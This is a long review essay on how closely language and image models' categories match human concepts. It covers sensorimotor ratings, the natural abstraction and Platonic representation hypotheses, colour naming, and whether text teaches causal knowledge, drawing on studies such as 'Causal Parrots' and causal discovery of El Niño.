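If a model learned its categories from text, it should match people worst on what they learn with their bodies and seldom write down. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,442 words, then compared the results with ratings that psychologists had already collected from thousands of people.

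Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. Another six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body. The last five measured how much people experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the foot or the torso.

The researchers checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's as closely as another person's did. This table shows on how many scales they found no sign that the model did worse.

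| Model | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The decline from left to right is clear, but the order of the last two columns is less certain. In a comparison of similarity matrices, the OpenAI models did much worse on movement than on the senses, while the Google models did about equally badly on both. GPT-4's ratings for hand actions agreed with a person's ratings more closely than people's ratings agreed with one another, but its largest shortfall was in hearing.

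Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble with movement because people write about it less, or because learning about it requires a body. The first explanation seems a good one for the torso, since few writers mention what their torso does when they pick a flower. People write a great deal about what they do with their hands, which would fit GPT-4's success with hands.

If a model trained only on text matches people on some scale, then language contains enough information to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing from the text or that particular model may not have extracted it. GPT-3.5, for example, failed on scales where later models might succeed. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, consider the study a useful way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts,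 but a model's failure does not reliably show that the senses contribute something language lacks.

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on pictures as well as text, so the researchers compared them with their companies' text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people associate with sight. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. This suggests that pictures helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant words are already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, which left GPT-4 little room to improve on that scale.

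Some difference between models' categories and people's remains even when models are given pictures. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and 18 people made odd-one-out choices among pictures of one shape in 32 materials. The model's choices agreed with people's 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A model could match people poorly on these scales and still have a good category of flowers, because the scales measure how people experience flowers. It could sort flowers from other plants, and extend a new fact from roses to tulips, without being able to predict how much people use their torsos to pick flowers.

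### Why the results conflict

A model's vectors and its answers can give different measures of how similar objects are. Du and colleagues compared the two for 48 objects, using a smaller Llama model and Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model that also takes in pictures. For Llama, the similarity matrix from its answers had a correlation of only 0.55 with the one from its vectors. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation was 0.38.

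Llama's answers and vectors matched people about equally well (0.51 and 0.49), while Qwen2-VL's answers matched people much better than its vectors did (0.70 and 0.42). But Qwen2-VL's vectors came from the part of the model that processes pictures, before its language part contributed, so they leave out some of what the model could use to answer. Vectors in general also hold information irrelevant to a particular question, such as how a word is used in a sentence, and a simple similarity score includes all of it. The weak typicality correlations that Shani and colleagues found may therefore underestimate how well those models would match people's judgments if asked directly.

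The results also depend on how researchers obtain the vectors. Shani and colleagues' pessimistic result shows what a model represents when given a single word, while the optimistic result from Xu, Zhang and colleagues shows what it can represent when given a definition and up to dozens of examples of the task. With only one example, Llama's vectors were less settled and its answers less accurate.

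How fine a distinction each study tested explains more of the conflict. Every study that tested broad divisions found a fair match, including the one on emotions. The match weakens for questions within a category, such as which birds are the best examples, how varied cases of guilt are, or what comes to mind for justice besides other words. Models also seem to learn the broad divisions more easily. Shani and colleagues examined one model at 57 points during its training. Its match with the human categories rose from almost nothing to 0.45 in about the first fifth of the training steps, then improved slowly.

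Newer and larger models match human categories more closely on some measures but not on others. The 2023 paper *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reported that bigger and better models organised concepts more like WikiData, a large public database of facts. In the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, larger models also gave better direct ratings, but their property lists did not improve. In the emotion study, some of the newest models had the least human-like structure.

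Some models may also have been trained on the human ratings they are compared with, because psychologists publish their ratings and developers collect text from much of the internet. Xu, Peng and colleagues checked their results against further sets of human ratings, but those were public as well. The emotion study avoids this problem because its researchers wrote new scenarios with the help of a model and collected new ratings from people. Shani and colleagues had to digitise the old typicality data themselves, so models are less likely to have been trained on a machine-readable version. Both studies found a gap between models and people, as one would expect if memorised ratings improve the match in other studies. But memorisation can't fully explain why the results differ, because people's property lists were also public and the models still matched them badly.

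Most of the tests of application also used ordinary examples, such as a dictionary definition of the moon, rather than hard cases like maize among soybeans. Odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects are harder to memorise because there are so many possible combinations, but they don't test categories that depend on what somebody wants.

Two of these findings hold for models of 2026. The properties they list freely match people's poorly, though their direct ratings match better, and their categories of emotion are too sharp. The odd-one-out results come from GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and Llama 3, and the results for separate senses and body parts come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The direct ratings of 2026 include colour, taste and movement, but the 0.76 is an average over all 14 scales, so the match could still be weakest for movement. The typicality result comes from the vectors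 of open models, and a current model's answers about robins and penguins could be much closer to people's.

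## Does the match come from language or from the world?

A language model's broad categories could match people's without having come from people, just as two surveyors who independently map the same island will draw much the same coastline. Perhaps any capable learner would sort animals into dogs, cats and birds, and text is only one way of learning about them.

Categories inherited from language should be weak or absent in learners that have never had any human language, whereas categories that the world imposes should turn up in every good learner, including future systems that learn mostly from cameras or from trial and error.

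### Concepts that carry over between minds

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that the world favours certain concepts, so a wide variety of minds will arrive at them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that supports part of this idea. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different concepts. The theorem identifies when Alice can be sure that her concept follows from Bob's, whatever his concepts are.

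Suppose Alice describes the gas in a container by its temperature, and consider two well-separated portions of the gas. Temperature has two useful properties:

- Either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.
- Once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one portion tell her nothing more about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call a concept with both properties a natural latent. Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature but has his own concept that accounts for everything the two portions have in common. Each portion is enough to determine the temperature, so temperature is one of the things they have in common, and Bob's concept must contain it.

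Alice's concept is guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if it has the first property, which is that it follows from either portion alone. Bob could use the complete state of one portion as his concept, since that accounts for whatever the two portions share. If Alice's concept didn't follow from that portion alone, it wouldn't follow from Bob's concept.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where 1 bit would mean having no idea. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side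 came up more often.

Dogs seem to fit the same pattern. An observer can learn what dogs are generally like from the dogs of one town, and once she has, those dogs give her little more information about the dogs of a distant town.

The theorem shows that Bob's concepts contain the information, but not that he thinks in terms of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to converge on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest concept that accounts for what the two parts share, and a learner with limited capacity has reason to keep only that. They also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. The infants who accepted a cat after seeing only dogs had partly done this, but hadn't yet found the boundary that adults name.

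Some parts of the world have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the same things, which isn't true of a child who watches dogs and a model that predicts sentences.

### Pictures and text as views of one world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on pictures, text or any other data are converging on one statistical model of reality. In Plato's terms, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events, and better models recover more of those events.

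They prove a version of this for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description. Suppose a leash appears in 5% of all scenes but in 40% of scenes with a dog. A dog makes a leash 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio, log₂ 8 = 3 bits, is called pointwise mutual information. Certain training methods produce vectors whose similarity equals this number, apart from a constant. If people described every scene in full, "dog" and "leash" would occur together in text as often as dogs and leashes do in pictures, so a network trained on text and one trained on pictures would arrive at the same similarities.

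Real writers leave things out, and they mention black sheep more readily than white ones. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof covers only the idealised case, and they ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They still expect convergence in practice, because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

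### Dog, weed and promise again

The explanations make different predictions about the three example categories.

| Category | Inheritance from text | Natural abstraction | Platonic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | A text-trained model has the category that people name | Any learner that predicts animals well has an equivalent concept | Image models and text models agree on what is most like a dog |
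| Weed | A text-trained model separates maize as a crop from maize as a weed | A learner finds the category if it has to predict what gardeners do | Partial agreement at best, since a picture seldom shows whether anyone wants the plant |
| Promise | A text-trained model has it, and a learner without language probably doesn't | A learner finds it if it has to predict how people deal with one another | Little agreement, since promises have no typical appearance |

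All three predict that a text-trained model will have the category "dog", so finding it there doesn't help us choose between them. A learner without human language would be a better test.

For "weed" and "promise", inheritance and natural abstraction are partly compatible. Text records what people do and want, and "weed" may be the best concept for predicting what gardeners do. A model trained on text could then find the category in the way Wentworth describes and still inherit it from gardeners, because it found the category in their sentences.

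### How far image models and language models agree

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, an image model found the ten most similar pictures, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the proportion of matching items in the two lists, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten.

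Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher by chance. A network with more layers gives researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and they usually report the best pair. Networks with longer vectors also score higher on some measures even when the data are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched.

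After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data no longer showed a clear trend. On one of them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore seem to match image models more closely in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

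Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the nearest-neighbour score measures only broad categories. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain nothing very similar to a particular car. When they searched 15 million pictures and captions, the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both models find closer matches, but fewer of these are the same. Two image models, or two language models, still agreed fairly well in the larger collections.

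The score stayed stable when the researchers let the lists grow with the collection. A list of the nearest 1% tests broad categories, because in a collection of 15 million it has 150,000 entries. In another test, they averaged all the pictures, and all the captions, in each category of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The similarities between categories correlated at 0.79 between pictures and text, compared with 0.94 between the two image models that agreed least. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words.

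Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer match image models better as they improve at reasoning and general knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. They used careful descriptions of photographs instead, and found that language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also matched an image model better (r = 0.66). This held even after a model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length (r = 0.59), but it didn't hold for mathematics problems, which have less to do with what things look like. The best scores for an image model and a language model were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

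A weak match doesn't necessarily mean that the text lacks the information. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million weights, trained by a method other than predicting the next word, matched image models better than language models with up to 72 billion weights did.

The closest thing to a test of "promise" is in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026), which looked at analogies such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. If a model's vectors capture this analogy, France − Paris + London should be close to the UK. To test image models, the researchers collected about five to ten pictures for each of 746 words and averaged the pictures' vectors. The right answer was among the ten closest words more than 75% of the time for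 text models and less than 45% of the time for image models. Gideoni and colleagues think the likely reason is that pictures don't capture abstract concepts, or nouns such as countries and cities, very well. The comparison favours text somewhat, because the analogies come from a set that other researchers made to test word vectors.

Image models and language models share broad categories, but this is weaker evidence for the world's influence than it seems. People decide what to photograph, where to stand and which pictures to post. An image model trained on these pictures learns from those choices, even if it is trained without any text. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement is to be expected from models trained on overlapping internet data. An image model trained on footage from cameras that nobody aimed would be a better test.

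*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and, in poor light, to foxes. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog or dimly lit fox" and always be right. Similarly, a language model's state for "dog" could represent dogs or only what people call dogs. The state would probably have the same ten nearest neighbours either way.

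### Image models with and without labels

Researchers can also keep the pictures the same and vary the language. If human categories can be learned from pictures alone, adding labels or captions should make little difference to how well an image model's categories match people's.

*Language modulates vision* (2025) compares three models with people's judgements of how related objects are. MoCo was trained only on pictures, ResNet-50 on pictures with one-word labels, and CLIP on pictures with captions. The match with people improved in that order. But CLIP was also trained on many more pictures than the others, so captions may not fully explain its lead.

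*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports a stricter test. A program received two unlabeled tables of similarities among 1,854 objects, one from people and one from a model, and had to match the objects using only the pattern of similarities. With some of the models trained on labels or captions, it matched about 10% of the objects correctly. It did no better than chance with any model trained only on pictures, and its best result with those models was 1.46%.

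Several of the successful models first learned from pictures alone and were then trained on labels. Models trained only on pictures stayed at chance, so the labels probably caused the improvement. However, many models trained with labels or captions also did no better than chance in the program's best solution, so labels help but don't guarantee a match.

More language doesn't always improve the match. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that models trained to sort pictures into a few very broad classes matched people's similarity judgements better than models trained on 1,000 classes. They also did better than CLIP and other models trained on far more pictures. A detailed vocabulary can't have produced this match. The broad classes may have forced the models to ignore details that people also ignore.

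A label also gives these models less information than a word gives a child. During training, "dog" is only a number that the dog pictures share, and the model never sees it in a sentence. The label's effect is therefore evidence that being told which things belong together makes a learner's categories more human, as it did for the infants who heard one name for every drawing, but it isn't evidence about what sentences add.

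These results count against the strong claim that any learner can find human categories in pictures. A better learner might still find them. Infants see objects move and handle them, whereas most of these models learned from separate still photographs.

### A chess player without human games

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. Its training included no human games or writing about chess, so its concepts of good play can't have come from people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

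In one example, a grandmaster tried four puzzles based on a single concept and never found AlphaZero's plan. After training on puzzles of this kind, the grandmaster found the plan in two out of four. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked a weakening pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

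After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, a grandmaster called its move "clever" and explained how it provokes a weakness. AlphaZero had learned without any human data, yet a person could understand its idea and explain it in ordinary chess vocabulary, much as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But the grandmaster hadn't found the idea alone, so shared rules don't lead every strong player to the same concepts.

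An improvement from zero to two out of four could easily be luck, and the researchers only speculate that people can learn this concept. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for natural abstraction, because AlphaZero and the grandmaster play the same game with the same goal. A learner with none of a gardener's goals would have much less in common with the gardener.

### Colour words and compression

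People and models may also have similar categories because both have to compress what they know. A language can't have a separate word for every shade, because no one could learn them all, but it needs more than one colour word to convey anything about colour.

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes the information bottleneck, a way to measure this trade-off that Zaslavsky and three colleagues applied to colour words in 2018. A vocabulary's complexity is how much information its words carry about what the speaker has in mind. Its accuracy is how much information they carry about the actual colour, which the speaker may have perceived imperfectly.

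Suppose there are four equally common colours, two similar reds and two similar blues. A speaker always knows whether she has seen a red or a blue, but she mistakes the shade a quarter of the time. Three possible vocabularies compare as follows:

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for both reds, one for both blues | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One word for the lighter red and lighter blue, one for the darker two | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
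| A word for each of the four colours | 2 bits | 1.19 bits |

The first two vocabularies are equally complex, but the first is much more accurate because it groups the shades that people confuse. Giving each of the four colours its own word doubles the complexity but adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the colour vocabularies of different languages and the colour terms researchers elicit from language models both come close to the best possible trade-off. Neural networks that communicate with one another also develop efficient colour names, according to the title of a study cited in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026).

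The networks that communicate provide better evidence than language models do that compression is an independent cause. A language model's efficiency is hard to interpret because English is efficient, so a model that only copied English speakers would score well. An efficient vocabulary unlike that of any human language would be a clearer sign that the model had compressed on its own.

How efficient a category is also depends on what information a learner needs to keep. "Weed" is an efficient word for people who clear flower beds, and "promise" is efficient for people who rely on one another. A learner with other needs could compress information just as well using different categories.

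Colour is also one of Huh and colleagues' best examples of convergence. They worked out the similarities between colours from how often colour words occur together in text, and separately from how often coloured pixels occur together in photographs. Both sets of similarities roughly matched how people perceive colours. But human vision had shaped both sets of data. It influences what people write, and cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor.

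The match is weaker for fine differences in colour. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compares the colours that image models can't tell apart with those that people can't. The best model's overlap with people was about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. Models trained with language ranked both first and near the bottom, so language made no consistent difference.

### Which language's blue?

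Compression can't explain every colour boundary, because different vocabularies can be about equally efficient. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), while English uses "blue" for both. Neither efficiency alone nor the colours themselves determine where a model trained on both languages draws its boundary, so colour is a good place to look for categories inherited from language.

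Pretraining should favour keeping both colour systems, since the model has to predict Russian writers as well as English ones. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes evidence that a model's middle layers put sentences with the same meaning close together whatever language they are in, and that models trained on English, Chinese and French arrive at a common space. A shared space works well for a sentence that means the same in all three languages, but it is less clear what happens to "blue" and *siniy*, which have different meanings.

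Researchers could test this by describing two colours to a model as amounts of red, green and blue light, without using colour words, and asking in Russian and in English how similar they are. If the model rates two blues on either side of the Russian boundary as less alike only when the question is in Russian, it has separate colour categories for each language. If the boundary makes no difference in either language, the Russian distinction may affect only the model's choice of words. If it makes a difference in both, the model has carried a Russian category over into English.

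## Does text carry the causal knowledge behind a category?

Two people can agree about which things are alike without either knowing why. The reason they are alike often matters more than the resemblance, because it determines what happens when someone tries to change things.

Doctors used to diagnose consumption by a lasting cough, fever and severe weight loss. In 1882 Robert Koch identified a bacterium that caused many of these cases, and doctors came to define tuberculosis as infection with it. The new category had different members. A patient who coughs and wastes away from lung cancer doesn't have tuberculosis, while someone whose only symptom is swollen glands in the neck may well have it. The new category also predicts the effects of treatment. The antibiotics that help tuberculosis patients with a cough also help those with swollen glands, but they don't treat the cancer.

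Tuberculosis is a causal category, one that groups things because they respond alike to an intervention or produce the same effects. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, define such groupings exactly. Two states x₁ and x₂ belong to the same causal class if, for every outcome y,

P(y | man(x₁)) = P(y | man(x₂))

Here man(x) means that somebody sets the thing to state x without directly changing anything else. Total cholesterol fails this test because a doctor could raise a patient's total to the same level by adding either LDL ("bad" cholesterol) or HDL ("good" cholesterol), which have different effects on heart disease.

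### Why watching usually isn't enough

Countries whose people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) mentions a correlation of 0.791. Wealth probably leads to both, and nobody thinks that chocolate produces laureates.

A simplified version of their example shows why the figures can't settle the matter. Suppose half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of producing many laureates. Poor countries do neither. Then 1/2 of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate produce many laureates, compared with 1/6 of the others.

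Suppose instead that wealth is irrelevant and chocolate produces laureates. A quarter of countries eat a lot of it, which gives them a 1/2 chance of having many laureates, and the others have a 1/6 chance. A table of chocolate and laureates would look the same as in the first case. But if every country started eating a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at 1/4 in the first case and rise to 1/2 in the second.

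Data from more countries wouldn't help. A theorem about causal inference shows that observations can't settle such questions without some causal assumptions. Sometimes a plausible assumption is enough, such as one about the form of the relationship and the noise in the data, but often nobody has a good one.

If the reader believes it, a one-sentence report of an experiment can settle whether eating chocolate helps people win prizes. An example is "The government gave every household free chocolate for twenty years, and the country produced no more laureates than before." A generic such as "chocolate eaters win prizes" can't settle the question because it leaves the cause open.

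### When a causal claim conflicts with the evidence

*Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations* (Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2015) tested how children weigh what someone tells them about a cause against what they see. Seventy four- and five-year-olds saw a box that seemed to light up and play music when certain blocks sat on it, though an experimenter controlled it with a hidden switch. An adult told them that one of two blocks almost always made the box go and the other almost never did. She said either that she knew this from playing with the blocks or that she was only guessing.

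Some children then chose a block straight away. All 16 chose the recommended block if the adult had claimed to know, and 11 of 16 did if she had guessed. Other children first watched a second experimenter try both blocks. The recommended one worked on two of six tries and the other on two of three. When the experimenter asked which was better, 10 of 19 children still named the recommended block if the adult had claimed to know, but only 2 of 19 did if she had guessed.

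In a second experiment, the block the adult recommended never worked in six tries, and the other block always did. All 32 children named the other block, however confident the adult had been.

Bridgers and colleagues compare this pattern to Bayesian inference, and a rough calculation supports the comparison. Assume that the better block works two-thirds of the time and the worse one a third of the time. The tries in the first experiment are 2³ = 8 times as likely if the adult is wrong as if she is right. A child who thought a confident adult was right eight times in nine would then be undecided, much like the group that split 10 to 9. In the second experiment the ratio is 2¹², or 4,096, so no reasonable amount of trust in the adult would make her claim the more likely one. The calculation is only suggestive, because the share of children who choose a block doesn't measure how sure each child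 is.

The adult then returned with two new blocks and claimed to know which was better. Only 21 of 38 children followed her advice in the first experiment and 22 of 32 in the second. All 16 children who had seen nothing to contradict a confident adult followed her advice. Children trusted her less after a mistaken claim about a cause, but a bigger mistake didn't lower their trust further. They also didn't trust her more if she had admitted she was guessing.

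Children might have given the evidence more weight if they had tried the blocks themselves. According to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, children sometimes favour their own observations over other people's, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Naming the cause

A language model in pretraining can't try the blocks on the box, but its training text contains an enormous number of causal claims. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer causal questions. *Deep Causal Learning*, a 2022 survey that has since been updated, reports that the models beat existing algorithms at identifying which of two things causes the other. They also correctly answered 92% of questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, 20 percentage points more than earlier methods, and identified necessary and sufficient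 causes with 86% accuracy.

The older algorithms worked from measurements, such as the altitudes and temperatures of many towns, while the language models worked from the names and descriptions of the variables. Lupyan and colleagues cite the results as evidence that predicting text can teach a model causal links that researchers had thought unlearnable from passive observation. But people write down which way a cause runs, so text contains information that the table of chocolate and laureates lacks. For example, a hiking guide that advises packing a jumper because it gets colder as you climb already states that altitude affects temperature.

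Zečević and colleagues criticise one of the tests behind these results, a collection of 108 pairs of causes and effects. Its compilers don't guarantee that all the answers are right. One pair is the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. Zečević and colleagues call good scores on such a test meaningless, which seems too strong, because wrong answers in the key would normally lower a good model's score. A more serious worry is that the models might have read the answers, since the collection was public.

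GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and researchers have moved on from single pairs of variables to whole systems of them. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) describes finding every link among a set of variables as the harder task. Ten variables form 45 pairs. Effects can also be indirect, so a learner that knows A affects C must still work out whether it does so only through B. One method from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a model all the variables at once and asks only which links must exist and which can't, for example because an effect would come before its cause.

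*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues for limiting the models' role further. It reports that their answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the quality of the text, and that giving them the measurements doesn't reliably help. One would expect this if the models mostly recall the direction of causation instead of inferring it from data.

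### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues think that recall explains all of the models' success. They start from the theorem that observations alone can't settle causal questions. Although pretraining is passive observation, they point out that a language model can still answer such questions correctly, because the text it observes can state causal facts. "Altitude" and "colder" occur together in encyclopaedias because somebody has already worked out how altitude affects temperature, and a model can learn this association between words as it learns any other.

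"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant causal fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. If so, the model is a "causal parrot" that recites causal knowledge but can't produce its own.

They say that proving the conjecture would require identifying where the causal facts in the text came from, showing that repeating them gave the lowest error, and showing that models do repeat them. They consider the first two tasks infeasible or nearly so, and test only how well models answer. But the conjecture is compatible with almost any score, because a model may answer correctly when the fact was in the text and wrongly when the fact was missing or the model hadn't memorised it.

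Invented words provide a better test, because no text describes what they cause. Zečević and colleagues told models, for example, that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. They also asked about things with no such connection. Some questions used familiar terms, such as rising temperatures, melting poles and people walking faster, while others used made-up words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". The table shows how many answers were right when the models saw no worked examples.

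| Model | Familiar words (of 5) | Invented words (of 6) | Both kinds (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Luminous | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| OPT | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions with invented words, and guessing would achieve this only once in 64 attempts. Its two mistakes involved familiar words, and Zečević and colleagues attribute such mistakes to its use of outside knowledge. With a few worked examples, it got all 15 questions right. Six questions are very few, but if the strict form of the conjecture were true, GPT-4 could not have answered any question about Quabs correctly.

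A weaker version of the conjecture survives. The questions stated every causal link the model needed, and text is full of arguments with the form "X causes Y, which causes Z". GPT-4 could combine causal facts it was given, but the test didn't require it to discover any. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites several early studies in which models did poorly at discovering new causal knowledge. The CORR2CAUSE task, described in *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), comes closer to testing this ability because it gives a model only statements about correlations and asks which causal conclusions follow.

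Zečević and colleagues also asked models about every pair of variables in six small systems whose causal links were supposedly known. The results were mixed, and GPT-3's answers changed considerably with the wording. One system, about an earthquake, a burglary and an alarm, included the variables "John calls" and "Mary calls". GPT-4 replied that it didn't know who these people were and so couldn't say what would make them call. This was a sensible answer, because a model can infer a variable's causes from its name only if people generally use that name for the same thing.

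### Learning how to experiment by reading

The theorem about observations is also a weaker objection to language models than it first appears. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper. Text describes many interventions and their results, from clinical trials to a programmer's attempts to fix a bug.

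Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner could pick up the method of experimenting from such records. They trained a network to imitate an expert working with systems of five linked quantities, A to E. The expert changed each quantity in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one quantity as large as possible. The links differed between systems, but D never affected E in the training records.

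The network then ran its own experiments on systems in which D had a strong effect on E. It found this link, used it, and scored close to the maximum. It can't have recited the link, because its training records never contained it. The network had learned purely by imitation how to find links.

One study tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward, but the model wasn't told which. It could change an object to make it stand out in one property, then see whether choosing it earned the reward. After reading four worked examples in which the relevant property was always, for example, colour or shape, the model could also succeed when texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

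The systems were tiny and allowed few experiments. The researchers also chose prompt examples that worked well on the two features those examples covered. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that learning from records is as good as experimenting, but their results show that a passive learner can do more than repeat the causal facts it has read.

Zečević and colleagues are probably right about where most of a model's causal knowledge comes from. They acknowledge that the same is true of people, who usually recall that it is colder higher up without consulting measurements. Getting a causal fact from testimony doesn't prevent a learner from reasoning with it, although the word "parrot" suggests a lack of understanding. But the learner does depend on what other people found out and on the categories they used to describe it.

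### Finding El Niño in maps of wind and water

An investigation of causes must begin with a choice of what could be a cause or an effect. Someone who asks whether chocolate produces Nobel laureates has already assumed that chocolate consumption is worth measuring. Researchers usually make this choice themselves, but a program can also search raw measurements for useful groupings.

Chalupka and colleagues tried this with the weather over the tropical Pacific. During El Niño, the winds from the east weaken and the water off South America becomes unusually warm, which affects weather around the world. They had 13,140 maps of wind and as many of sea temperature, covering 1979 to 2014. Each map was a grid of 495 numbers. The program received no information about when El Niño had occurred, and worked in three steps:

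1. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. The program grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions.
3. It grouped temperature maps by how likely they were to occur with each group of winds.

The researchers asked for four groups of each kind. One group of temperature maps matched El Niño, and another matched its opposite, La Niña, in which the water is unusually cold. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño group met the temperature threshold in the usual definition, and about 85% of the maps in the La Niña group met the opposite threshold. The El Niño group occurred only when the winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and it occurred about a quarter of the time under those winds.

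A standard program that sorted the temperature maps by resemblance identified El Niño less well than Chalupka and colleagues' method, even with 16 groups. Their method failed to find El Niño when they shuffled the dates so that winds no longer matched temperatures. El Niño therefore stands out more because of how the water temperature varies with the wind than because of how the map looks.

This doesn't prove that the program found a causal category, because the maps are observations and the temperature of the water also affects the wind. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, in systems without such feedback, groups based on observations almost always include every distinction that matters causally, but may also include some that don't. People chose the region, the two measurements and the number of groups, but nobody told the program which maps belonged together.

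### Asking a language model for the variables

Liu and colleagues get the variables from a language model instead. In their example, an online seller has thousands of reviews and wants to know what affects the ratings, but nobody has turned the reviews into variables. Their method, COAT, has a language model read some of the reviews and propose factors, which for a kettle might be its noise or how fast it boils. The model then scores each review on each factor.

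COAT uses a statistical algorithm, rather than the model's judgment about what causes what, to check which factors help to predict the rating. The algorithm also picks out the reviews whose ratings those factors don't explain, and the model reads these reviews and proposes more factors. The aim is to find a Markov blanket, which is a set of factors such that, once you know them, no other factor helps to predict the rating. Later versions of COAT also look for causal links among the factors.

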